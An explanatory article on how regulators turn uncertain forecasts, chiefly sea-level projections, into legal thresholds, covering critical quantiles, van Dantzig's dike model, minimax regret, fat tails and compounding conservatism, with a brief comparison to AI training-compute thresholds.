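# How regulators choose among forecast scenarios when setting statutory thresholds for technology risk

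## What is a forecast scenario, and how does it become a legal threshold?

Laws that guard against technological and natural hazards often set a numerical threshold. A building code sets how far a ground floor must stand above flood level, an encryption standard sets the length of a key, and several recent AI laws set an amount of computation above which a developer takes on extra duties. These thresholds stay fixed while seas rise and computers get faster, so whoever sets them has to rely on a forecast. There are usually several credible forecasts, some several times higher than others.

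Most of the vocabulary for choosing among forecast scenarios comes from climate science. Sea level is the easiest example to learn it from, because coastal agencies publish both the projections and the rules based on them.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and quantiles

A forecast, in the everyday sense, is a claim about what will happen. Regulators rarely have one, and scientists mostly give them projections instead. *Annex VII*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a possible future course of some quantity, conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true. A scenario is an internally consistent set of such assumptions, for instance about technology and prices. The companion glossary, the IPCC's *Annex I*, warns that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.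 For example, "under high emissions the sea rises 80 cm by 2100" is a projection based on a scenario's emissions path, and neither the projection nor the scenario indicates how likely high emissions are.

Even within one scenario, scientists get a spread of results because they do not know exactly how the ice and the ocean will respond. A quantile is the value that an uncertain quantity stays below with a given probability. The median is the 50th percentile, and one outcome in ten exceeds the 90th. In *Framework for High-End Estimates of Sea Level Rise for Stakeholder Applications*, Stammer, van de Wal and colleagues (2019) point out that the IPCC's "likely" range runs only from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, which leaves out the tails that a risk-averse planner most wants to see. The percentages also apply only within the scenario. A 5% chance of exceeding some level under high emissions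 is not the overall chance, which also depends on the other scenarios and how likely each one is.

American coastal agencies use "scenario" a little differently. The California Coastal Commission's *Sea Level Rise Policy Guidance* (2024) contrasts probabilistic projections, which start from assumptions about emissions, with scenarios that span the plausible range. The five scenarios in the California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) each begin from a round figure for global sea-level rise by 2100, from 0.3 to 2.0 metres. Scientists then pick out the IPCC projections that pass through that figure, so the amount of rise is set before the assumptions behind it.

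### What "high" can mean

A regulator who asks for "the high projection" may get any of three things. The first is a projection based on a pathway with high emissions or, for a technology, fast growth. The usual example is RCP8.5, a pathway on which greenhouse gases and other influences add more than 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. The second is a high quantile within any single pathway. The third is a worst case, the most that scientists consider plausible, often with no probability assigned.

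"High" can describe a scenario's emissions or a figure's place within that scenario's range, and the two don't always match. Stammer and colleagues cite the IPCC's 2013 ranges for sea-level rise by 2100, which are 0.28 to 0.61 metres on a low-emissions pathway and 0.52 to 0.98 metres on RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway. Because the ranges overlap, a figure from the high-emissions pathway can be smaller than one from the low-emissions pathway.

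English flood guidance combines all three. The Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments*, which developers use when they apply for planning permission, sets sea-level allowances at the 70th percentile ("higher central") and the 95th ("upper end"). For south-east England these are 1.20 and 1.60 metres by 2125. The Agency explains that 30% of the projections in the range exceed the 70th percentile. The Met Office's *Hunter-style Sea-Level Rise Allowances* adds two facts missing from the Agency's page, that both percentiles come from RCP8.5 and that experts selected them by judgement. If the world emits less than RCP8.5 assumes, the chance of exceeding "higher central" is below 30%. The Agency also asks for a sensitivity test using H++, a "credible maximum" of 1.9 metres by 2100, in cases such as new settlements and some major infrastructure.

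A worst case of this sort is a high-end scenario, a projection near the top of what scientists think possible, and its lack of a probability matters in law. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 490.3* (2024) also includes one, called "rapid ice melt." It defines the "high" projection as a 90th percentile, but "rapid ice melt" only as an amount that is plausible if ice shelves and cliffs become unstable. California's Ocean Protection Council considers it impossible to state how likely its High scenario is. An agency can weigh a 90th percentile against the cost of building higher, but it can't calculate expected damage from a scenario described only as plausible. Stammer and colleagues warn against comparing or combining figures from these different approaches as if they measured the same thing.

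### From projection to number

To turn a scientific forecast into a legal threshold, regulators must choose a source, a scenario, a quantile, a planning horizon (the date up to which the rule is meant to protect), a safety margin, and how to round the result. Suppose a coastal state wants to set how far new floors must stand above today's flood level. It has two scientific reports, and the newer one allows for faster loss of polar ice. The table starts from the mildest combination of choices and changes one at a time, keeping the earlier changes. All the figures are invented.

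| Choice | Change | Required height |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Older report, moderate emissions, median, 2070, no margin | 30 cm |
| Source | Newer report | 35 cm |
| Scenario | High emissions | 45 cm |
| Quantile | 95th percentile | 70 cm |
| Planning horizon | 2120 | 160 cm |
| Safety margin | Add 30 cm | 190 cm |
| Rounding | Up to the next half metre | 200 cm |

An official could defend 30 cm or 2 metres without misquoting either report. The planning horizon seems to account for most of the difference, though its share depends partly on the order of the steps. Suppose the high-emissions median for 2120 is 95 cm. If the state had moved the horizon first, switching to the 95th percentile would have added 65 cm instead of 25, because uncertainty widens with time. In the actual figures for New York City, in the department's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 490.4* (2024), the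 gap between the medium and high projections grows from 4 inches in the 2030s to 29 inches in 2100 and 118 inches in 2150, so the choice of percentile makes little difference to a rule that looks ten years ahead.

The choice of source can affect the figure a regulator adopts. In 2017, according to the California Coastal Commission, federal scientists included an "Extreme" scenario of 2.5 metres by 2100 because a 2016 study had found that Antarctic ice might collapse quickly. A 2021 study with revised air temperatures put the start of that melting about 25 years later, and the 2022 federal report dropped the scenario. New York's first official projections, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *New York's New Sea Level Rise Projections* (2017), reached a maximum of 75 inches by 2100 for the New York City area. In the 2024 edition, the high projection is 65 inches, and a separate column for rapid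 ice melt gives 114 inches. Sources also use different baseline periods, with England measuring the rise from 1981–2000 and New York from 1995–2014.

Florida's legislature rounds the time horizon, so an assessment for 2024 has a "20-year" horizon of 2040 and a "50-year" horizon of 2070. In California, rounding comes partly from software. One popular mapping tool offers only fixed water levels, including 2.5 and 3.3 feet, while the state's Intermediate scenario for 2100 is 3.1 feet. The California Ocean Protection Council's *FAQ for SLR Guidance* (2024) advises that planners need not match the exact figure as long as they cover the whole range from Intermediate to High.

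New York's building code is a real example of the full sequence. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *NYS Expands Flood Regulatory Framework with 500-Year and Sea Level Rise Provisions* describes the edition in force since 31 December 2025, which applies outside New York City. A new floor must stand at the level of a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, plus 2 feet of freeboard (spare height), plus 18 inches for sea-level rise near tidal waters. If the community's own flood map has a higher design level, that level applies. The state says it based the 18 inches on the medium projection for the 2050s. The department's tables put that projection at 14 inches for the middle Hudson, 16 for the lower Hudson and New York City, and 18 for Long Island, so the statewide figure equals the highest of the three.

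The horizon is the more debatable choice. A house finished in 2026 will be 33 years old when the 2050s end, whereas English planners must assume that housing lasts at least a century. On Long Island the medium projection for 2100 is 39 inches. The 18 inches and the freeboard add up to 42 inches, so the house would still clear the 1% flood in 2100, but by only 3 inches. A generous margin can therefore hide a short horizon from a reader who sees only the total.

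### Who makes the choice

Florida's legislature chose its scenarios in the statute itself. Under the Florida Legislature's *Resilient Florida Grant Program* (2025), local vulnerability assessments begun after 1 July 2024 must use at least the "intermediate-low" and "intermediate" scenarios that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published in 2022. Elected members voted on this choice, and anyone can look it up. The drawback is that the statute stays tied to the 2022 scenarios even if NOAA revises its science, though an assessment may instead use the state's own projections, which Florida's Chief Science Officer develops. The City of Satellite Beach's *Satellite Beach Vulnerability Assessment Report*, a draft prepared under the same section, gives the required pair as intermediate-low and intermediate-high, apparently from an earlier version of the statute. If so, the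 upper scenario that towns must study fell from 1.5 metres of global sea-level rise by 2100 to 1.0 metres.

New York's legislature delegated the choice to the environment department, ordering it to adopt projections by regulation and update them at least every five years. A regulation goes through public notice and comment, and opponents can challenge it in court, so the department has to give reasons. The process is also slow. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Adopt science-based state sea level rise projections* lists an update as due in February 2022, five years after the first edition, but the department didn't propose one until February 2024 and adopted it that September. The regulation provides a set of projections, but the department states in its *Notice of Adoption of 6 NYCRR Part 490, Projected Sea Level Rise* (2024) that the rule imposes no compliance obligations on anyone.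 The building code created the obligation, and its drafters chose the medium projection for the 2050s on the department's recommendation. Someone who thinks 18 inches is too low could therefore object to the projection in the regulation or to the code's choice of it.

Guidance is the quickest of the three to change because nobody has to vote on it. The Environment Agency's log lists eleven revisions since first publication, some of them substantial. A developer with good local evidence may use other figures, but in practice guidance can bind more tightly than its status suggests, because the Agency advises on planning applications and checks whether applicants have used its allowances. Officials can therefore change a number that affects what people build without the public argument that a bill or a regulation invites.

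### Protection thresholds and coverage thresholds

New York's 18 inches is a protection threshold, a legal number that sets how much protection to build. The length of an encryption key is another. Forecasts can also set coverage thresholds, which determine who must obey a rule. The Florida Legislature's *Public financing of construction projects within areas at risk* defines an "area at risk" as any place that would lie below the threshold for tidal flooding within 50 years under the highest of the required projections. A higher projection puts more land and more public building projects inside that area.

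The best-known coverage thresholds in AI law use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) stresses the difference between this total and a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly a thousand such chips running at full speed for a year. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. There is disagreement about what the total should include. A recital of the AI Act counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count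 only the main training run.

Laws use training compute because developers can estimate it before training a model, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it roughly tracks the model's capabilities and cost. Heim and Koessler defend it as an initial filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk.

A cautious regulator sets a floor height high but a compute threshold low. Setting the floor too high wastes concrete. A low compute threshold catches harmless models along with dangerous ones, while a high one lets some dangerous models through. How far to lean depends on the losses from each kind of error, which determine the critical quantile, the point in the forecast that minimises expected loss. A compute threshold also becomes outdated much faster than a floor height. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since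 2010. At that rate, training runs grow tenfold, the full difference between the European and American thresholds, in about 20 months.

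## Which projection should a regulator choose when the two errors cost different amounts?

If the sea rises more than a flood allowance, houses flood, and if it rises less, owners have paid for height they didn't need. Let cu be the cost of each missing foot of protection, minus what that foot would have cost to build, and let co be the cost of each excess foot. When both costs are proportional to the size of the error, a short calculation gives the best allowance.

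Suppose the allowance stands at x and the regulator considers one more inch. If the actual rise X turns out to be x or less, the inch does nothing and costs co per unit of height. If X exceeds x, the inch saves cu per unit. Adding height therefore pays for as long as cu × P(X > x) is larger than co × P(X ≤ x), and it stops paying when

P(X ≤ x) = cu / (cu + co)

The fraction on the right is the critical quantile. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Here is what it gives for a forecast that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with a mean of 3 feet and a standard deviation of 1 foot:

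| Cost of too little : too much | Critical quantile | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50th percentile | 3.00 ft |
| 4 : 1 | 80th | 3.84 ft |
| 9 : 1 | 90th | 4.28 ft |
| 19 : 1 | 95th | 4.64 ft |
| 99 : 1 | 99th | 5.33 ft |

The margin above the median also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. With a standard deviation of 2 feet, the 4-to-1 allowance would be 4.68 feet.

Every percentile implies a ratio between the harm of an underestimate and the harm of an overestimate, so none is neutral. The table gives this ratio when read from right to left. The risk analyst Adam Finkel points out in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that an agency using the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, while an agency using the median treats the two as equally bad. England's "higher central" flood allowance is the 70th percentile within a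 single emissions scenario. If it were also the 70th percentile across all scenarios, it would imply a ratio of only 7 to 3.

In the 4-to-1 case, if each foot of excess height counts as one unit of loss, the expected loss is 1.40 units at the 80th percentile, 1.75 at the 95th, 1.99 at the median and 2.34 at the 99th. A moderately overcautious regulator who chooses the 95th percentile therefore has a lower expected loss than one who ignores the asymmetry and chooses the median, but a regulator who chooses the 99th has a higher one.

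This result depends on losses being proportional to the error. If losses grow with the square of the error, equally in both directions, the best choice is the mean. Finkel also recommends the mean for the newsvendor problem, which is right only under squared loss. For a coverage threshold, where setting the number too high usually causes the larger loss, the formula for proportional losses gives a low quantile.

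### Van Dantzig's dike

In a real flood, the land behind a dike fills once the dike breaks, so the damage isn't proportional to the shortfall in height. On 1 February 1953 a storm broke Dutch dikes in 67 places, killed more than 1,800 people and caused 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. Until a few decades before the storm, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig instead asked what height would minimise the cost of building plus the expected cost of flooding.

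Let h be the height added to the existing dike. The model has five other quantities:

- p0 is the yearly chance that the water overtops the dike as it stands today.
- α measures how fast that chance falls as the dike rises, so that after raising it is p0·exp(−αh). High tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 followed such a curve closely.
- V is the value of everything behind the dike. A flood destroys all of it, and the model ignores partial losses.
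- δ is the discount rate. A fund that pays for expected flood damage every year for ever must hold one year's expected damage divided by δ.
- k is the cost of each extra metre of dike.

The total to minimise is k·h + V·p0·exp(−αh)/δ. (There is also a fixed cost of starting work, which doesn't affect the best height.) Each extra metre costs k and reduces the fund by α·p0·V·exp(−αh)/δ. Setting the two equal gives

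h = (1/α) · ln(α·p0·V / (δk))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the damage avoided by the first small increase in height, divided by the cost of building it. If it is below 1, the state should not raise the dike. The best height rises with the value of the land and the frequency of floods, and falls with construction costs and the discount rate. A larger α can raise or lower the best height, because each metre adds more safety but fewer metres are needed.

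Van Dantzig's pessimistic estimates for Central Holland were a yearly flood chance of 0.0038, 10 billion guilders at stake, a cost of 42 million guilders per metre of added height, an α of 2.6 per metre and a discount rate of 2% after allowing for growth in wealth. With these estimates, the fraction is about 118 and the added height is 1.83 metres. Because of the logarithm, doubling the value at stake adds only 27 cm. This made it hard to account for human lives, because any price per life that seemed acceptable barely changed the height, and van Dantzig thought an extra centimetre for human lives made no sense. Van Dantzig finally doubled V, more or less arbitrarily, and left the true factor to the responsible authorities.

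At the best height, the remaining yearly chance of a flood is δk/(αV), or about 1 in 31,000 on these figures. It doesn't depend on the original flood chance p0, so this is also a critical quantile. The costs and the slope of the curve determine which quantile of yearly high water to build for, and the tide records give the height of that quantile in metres.

Carel Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. Van Dantzig's fuller model includes growth, but it returns the dike to the same flood probability after each round of work. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* argues for keeping the expected yearly loss within bounds, so when the wealth behind a dike doubles, the acceptable flood chance should roughly halve. A fixed legal probability therefore becomes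 too lax as a country gets richer. This matters for Dutch standards, which are now based on allowable flood probabilities.

### The dispute over scenario probabilities

Both formulas require a single probability distribution for the future, so the regulator has to know how likely each emissions scenario is. Climate scientists have argued for about 25 years over whether to assign probabilities to these scenarios.

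In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios from six modelling teams and called them all equally valid, without assigning probabilities. They included a world that stays heavily dependent on fossil fuels (A1FI) and an egalitarian one that turns to clean technology (B1). The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, describes a long fight against this position, arguing that politicians need to know the odds as well as the consequences to weigh global warming against housing, security and health research. He gives the example of a 10-kilometre asteroid, which would be an unimaginable catastrophe but isn't governments' first priority because they know the odds are about one in 100 million a year. If scientists refuse to estimate the odds of the emissions scenarios, he argues, politicians will guess what the scientists think.

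Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) gave fuller reasons in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accept probabilities for physical quantities that scientists can check against temperature records, but not for population, technology and economic growth, because these depend on one another and the 21st century may not resemble the 20th. They also expect officials to believe whichever probability distribution suits their existing views, and to treat a published distribution as a fact about the world.

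Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, add that people react to forecasts, so a successful warning makes the outcome it describes less likely. This is a serious difficulty for a global emissions forecast but a minor one for a town setting floor heights, because the town's rule barely affects global emissions.

Schneider's evidence for the odds is thin. It includes shows of hands at lectures, where no more than half a dozen people among thousands ranked B1 as more probable than A1FI. These polls rank the two scenarios but don't measure how much their probabilities differ. Others have used more formal methods. For example, Webster et al. (2002) built a set of emissions scenarios with known probabilities. Few followed, and climate scenarios still almost never come with probabilities, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities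 to Climate Scenarios* (2025).

A regulator may not need a precise probability for each scenario. Suppose a moderate scenario gives a rise of 2 feet and a high one 4 feet, each with a standard deviation of half a foot, and each foot of allowance too little costs four times as much as a foot too much. If the high scenario has a 10% chance, the best allowance is 2.6 feet. At 30% it is 3.8 feet, and at 50% it is 4.1 feet. Most of the change comes as the chance passes 20%, which is one minus the critical quantile. A regulator who is confident that the chance is clearly above 20% can therefore set the rule without settling whether it is 30% or 50%, since the allowance differs by only 0.3 feet.

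This helps Schneider's opponents, because a rough judgement of how likely the high scenario is will often be enough, but the regulator still has to make that judgement. A regulator with these costs who adopts 2.6 feet has in effect decided that the high scenario is unlikely, whether or not the rule's explanatory notes mention probability.

### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for people who will not assign probabilities. Suppose the regulator knows only that the rise will be between 2 and 5 feet. Each foot of height costs 1 unit to build, and each foot of shortfall does 5 units of damage. As before, the net cost per foot is therefore 4 units for too little protection and 1 unit for too much.

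A regulator who follows maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Whatever the allowance, the worst outcome is a rise of 5 feet, and building for all 5 feet is the cheapest way to meet it. The regulator therefore sets the allowance at 5 feet, however improbable the last foot is.

Minimax regret also counts the waste. Regret is the difference between what the chosen option costs and what the best option would have cost in hindsight. If the regulator picks x, the largest possible regret from building too low is 4 × (5 − x), and from building too high it is x − 2. Raising x shrinks the former and increases the latter, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal:

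4 × (5 − x) = x − 2, which gives x = 4.4 feet

| Rule | What the regulator must know about the rise | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle of the distribution | 3.00 ft |
| Critical quantile | The distribution | 3.84 ft |
| Minimax regret | The lowest and highest possible values | 4.40 ft |
| Maximin | The highest possible value | 5.00 ft |

The 4.4 feet lies 80% of the way from 2 to 5, and 80% is again the critical quantile. With these losses, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating every value in the range as equally likely, even though it doesn't explicitly use probabilities.

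Minimax regret also ignores everything between the end points of the range. A hundred new studies that all estimated 3 feet would leave the answer at 4.4 feet, but a single study that moved the top of the range from 5 feet to 8 would raise it to 6.8. Each foot the range extends upward adds 0.8 feet to the rule, and each foot it extends downward subtracts 0.2. Whoever decides which extremes are plausible therefore sets the threshold. When US federal scientists dropped their 2.5-metre "Extreme" scenario in 2022, the highest remaining scenario was 2.0 metres. A state applying minimax regret at these costs would have had to cut its allowance by 40 cm, even if the likely range had not moved.

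Maximin also may not give a clear answer when both errors can be catastrophic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong demand for precaution rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. Maximin gives a clear answer in the flood example only because overbuilding wastes money but harms nobody. A ban on a new drug is different because patients may die from taking the drug or from going without it.

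Robust decision making is a method for deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values. Lempert and colleagues contrast it with "predict-then-act", in which analysts first estimate probabilities and then rank the policies. Robust decision making starts with the policies. Analysts use a computer to generate thousands of plausible futures, test each policy in all of them, and separate the futures where it does well from those where it fails. They then look for what the failures have in common and for cheap ways to guard against them. They consider probabilities last, when they work out how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to become the better choice.

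In the flood example, suppose officials will tolerate a regret of up to 2.5 units. An allowance of 3 feet then fails if the rise exceeds about 3.6 feet, and one of 4 feet fails only if it exceeds about 4.6 feet. An allowance of 5 feet fails if the rise is less than 2.5 feet. The officials can then debate whether a rise above 4.6 feet is more plausible than one below 2.5 feet, which is a much narrower question than the shape of the whole distribution. Lempert and colleagues admit that the method is in many respects more subjective than the usual one. Analysts choose the models, the ranges and the list of policies, and the method can't reveal failures in futures they leave out. The extremes still influence the choice, though the method makes their influence easier to see.

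### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down for climate change because its risks have a fat-tailed distribution, in which the chance of extreme values falls off slowly, as a power of their size rather than exponentially. Scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, and a society that dislikes risk values each remaining unit of consumption more highly as it gets poorer. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite, and the society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

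William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, also economists, replied in 2011. Nordhaus showed that the infinite result requires the special assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay nearly everything it had to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of ruin, which real societies don't do. Pindyck observed that if that value has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had already said that limiting the value of survival makes the result finite, but the result then depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

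For a legal threshold, the replies seem right about the infinite expected loss. An official can't use it to choose between 4 feet and 6, or to rank one potential catastrophe against another. If losses are proportional to the size of the miss, the critical quantile stays finite however fat the tail is. Van Dantzig's model also caps the loss, because a flood can't destroy more than V.

Weitzman's concern still matters when the costs are very unequal. A fat-tailed forecast (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom) can have the same median and 80th percentile as the normal forecast from the start of this section. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, both give 3.84 feet. At 99 to 1, the normal forecast gives 5.3 feet and the fat-tailed one 6.9, and at 999 to 1 the figures are 6.1 and 11.8. Decades of data may not be enough to tell the two curves apart, since they differ mainly in events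 that have hardly ever happened.

Dike builders are in this position, and van Dantzig noticed that the highest floods on record lay above the fitted exponential curve. Replacing that curve with a power law that has the same starting chance and initial slope raises the best added height from 1.83 metres to 2.06 metres. The extra 23 cm is worth having, but cost-benefit analysis still works in this case.

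### Compounding conservatism

Regulators usually multiply or add several uncertain quantities and choose a cautious value for each, rather than picking one percentile from one distribution. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes this practice in cancer regulation at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's assessors estimated how much of a chemical factories emit, how much of it people take in, and how much cancer each dose causes, and they tended to estimate high at each step. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor uses twice the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

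Multiplying cautious estimates also gives a result at a much higher percentile than the estimates themselves. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent lognormal factors (their logarithms are normally distributed), and the logarithm of each has standard deviation s. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645s above its median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the product of the three 95th-percentile values is 3 × 1.645s = 4.93s above the median risk on that scale. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the risk's logarithm is √3 × s = 1.73s. The estimate is therefore 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile.

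Choosing the 95th percentile implies a cost ratio of 19 to 1 under the critical-quantile formula. Multiplying three factors, each set at its 95th percentile, implies a ratio of about 450 to 1, which the agency probably did not intend. To reach the 95th percentile overall, the assessor would need to set each factor near its 83rd percentile.

Finkel, who calculated the 99.8th percentile, was correcting critics who had exaggerated the problem. They had multiplied the 5% chances together, as if the estimate could be too low only when every factor was too low at once. This gives 1 in 3 million for five factors. Finkel compares that with the true figure of about 1 in 500 for three factors, which is unfair because the critics' method gives 1 in 8,000 for three. They were therefore wrong by a factor of about 17. The compounding also depends on the factors being independent. If all three always rise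 and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of their product. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, likewise found dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others.

Nichols and Zeckhauser worry more about uneven exaggeration of risks than about exaggeration itself. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the agency bans B and industry switches to A, more people get cancer. Something similar nearly happened in 1985, when the EPA wanted to cut lead in petrol and critics warned that the change would add benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from doses more than 1,000 times higher than the public's exposure, but for lead it counted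 only harms seen near current levels. The lead rule survived partly because even the inflated benzene estimate was small. Further analysis also indicated that cutting lead would reduce benzene emissions overall, because leaded petrol would disable fewer catalytic converters, and this probably mattered more politically.

One proposal is for assessors to report the expected value of a risk and for officials to apply society's preferences afterwards. For example, one chemical may be known to carry a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, while another is 95% likely to be harmless and 5% likely to carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. An agency that compares upper bounds will avoid the second chemical, although its expected risk is half as large.

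This is compatible with the critical quantile. The formula needs a distribution for the final quantity that has not been shifted toward caution, and it applies the difference in costs once, at the end. Building caution into each input counts that difference several times, by an amount nobody has calculated. Van Dantzig met this problem in 1956 when he set every doubtful constant to its worst reasonable value and got a dike height of 6.73 metres above the reference level. He thought the combination too pessimistic and, after trying several more reasonable ones, judged about 6 metres safe enough.

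### The case for conservative defaults

Finkel defends the EPA's practice of using cautious assumptions unless better data displace them, partly on mathematical grounds. When uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, a few very high values pull the mean far above the median. In Finkel's example, a lognormal estimate with a median of 10 and an uncertainty factor of 25 has a mean of 36.5 and a 95th percentile of 141. If a risk is the product of three factors, each uncertain by a factor of 100, the mean is above even the 95th percentile. In that case, an agency following Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice to use the mean would adopt a higher number than one using the supposedly alarmist 95th percentile.

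This defence applies much better to cancer risks than to sea levels. A symmetrical forecast has the same mean and median, so a coastal agency with one can't justify a high percentile this way and has to rely on the cost of flooding.

Finkel also argues that upper confidence limits are more stable than best-fitting estimates. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories run the same animal test and their results differ by a single tumour. Their best-fitting estimates of the risk at a low dose differ by a factor of 174, while their upper confidence limits differ by 25%. A legal limit based on the best fit could therefore change enormously because of a chance difference in one rat.

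Assessments also leave things out. In the 1980s they usually ignored the vapour people breathe in the shower, which can matter more than the water they drink. They also assumed that everyone is equally susceptible to carcinogens, whereas Finkel tentatively estimated that one person in twenty is about 25 times as susceptible as the average. Assumptions considered cautious can also understate risk. For vinyl chloride, extrapolating in a straight line from the high-dose tests gave a potency nine times lower than the low-dose tests did. Excess caution in one step may make up for a missing step elsewhere, but only by luck, and Finkel agrees that getting the right answer from a series of wrong ones is unsatisfying.

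Replacing a default with "better science" can introduce new judgements that are harder to spot. In 1987 the EPA cut its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It relied on an industry model with 46 biological parameters, each fixed at its best estimate. When two government scientists let all 46 vary over plausible ranges, they found a chance of more than 5% that the EPA should have raised its potency estimate.

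Finkel concedes that some defaults discourage research. If an agency always uses the animal test that gives the highest risk, a manufacturer has no reason to pay for another one, because a new result can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have the agency use all the available tests. Finkel accepts pooling data but warns against averaging contradictory theories, since the weights hide value judgements. That is true, but an agency with two rival theories of how a chemical causes cancer, or two models of how an ice sheet melts, has to weight them somehow, and using only the more alarming one gives it a weight of 100%.

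## Which projections have coastal and flood regulators chosen?

Coastal planners use very different projections of sea-level rise, and many of them plan on a single figure. The broadest evidence comes from *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections* (Hirschfeld, Behar and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 253 practitioners in 49 countries between November 2020 and August 2021. Most worked for local or regional governments. Of all respondents, 72% came from places that had formally adopted documents containing sea-level projections, 26% were trying to use projections without a formal policy, and 2% were not using them.

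The researchers also asked how each place sets out its projections, and 143 answers fitted one of four standard forms. Of these, 53% used a single figure, 14% a low and a high figure, 20% a low, a middle and a high figure, and 13% those three plus a high-end scenario. The single figures for 2100 ranged from zero, in eight places, to 2.03 metres, in Hayward, California, with a median of 0.90 metres.

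Planning on a single figure can be reasonable, since an engineer has to build to one height and the critical quantile is also one figure. It matters whether planners looked at the range and the cost of flooding before choosing that figure, but the survey doesn't show whether they did. Respondents ticked most of the uses on the list, so the researchers couldn't match a projection to a type of decision. Robert Nicholls, a co-author quoted in the Tyndall Centre's *Global Study Finds Planners Using a Wide Variety of Sea-Level Rise Projections*, is still concerned that so many users consider only one projection.

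The percentages are rough. The team recruited by snowball sampling, in which contacts suggest further contacts, and says the data don't support firm statistical inferences. Planners who ignore sea-level rise had little reason to answer, so 72% is probably too high for coastal planners in general. Half the respondents were North American, which also affects the 53%. In the United States, only 14 of the 58 respondents with a standard form (24%) used a single figure, compared with 62 of 85 (73%) elsewhere. With fewer Americans in the sample, single figures would have looked much more common and high-end scenarios rarer, since 17 of the 19 places using a high-end scenario were American.

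Hirschfeld and colleagues think official guidance explains much of this. California's guidance at the time highlighted an extreme scenario of 3 metres by 2100, while British Columbia, where most of the Canadian respondents worked, recommended 1 metre. In Canada, 16 of 19 respondents used a single figure.

### How local figures compare with the science

*Evaluating knowledge gaps in sea-level rise assessments from the United States* (Garner, Sosa and colleagues, 2023) compares published local assessments with the regional projections in the IPCC's latest report. It finds that at least 56% of the communities in its database underestimate the upper end of future sea-level rise. The *Database of US Regional Sea-level Rise Assessment Reports (Current for 2021)* contains nearly 400 projections for 54 locations, so the 56% would be about 30 places. The figure isn't an estimate for all American coastal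 towns.

The underestimates come partly from how the assessments present their results. In the South, 88% of the projections for 2100 were single estimates, whereas 77% in the Northeast and 83% in the West gave a range. No southern projection went beyond 2100. A town that publishes only a central estimate has no upper end to plan for. Timing probably matters too. The database includes reports published up to the end of 2021, only months after the IPCC released the projections that Garner's team compared them with, so most local authors could not have known about those projections. Such a shortfall shows that a town's figures are out of date, which is a problem for anyone building there, but it doesn't show that the town preferred a low number.

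Of the roughly 260 figures that survey respondents gave for 2100, 119 were above 0.98 metres, the top of the IPCC's 2013 likely range for high emissions. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but both are possible because the places differ so much. The IPCC range is also an older, global one that leaves out less likely outcomes, and some respondents may have included storm surge or sinking land in their figures.

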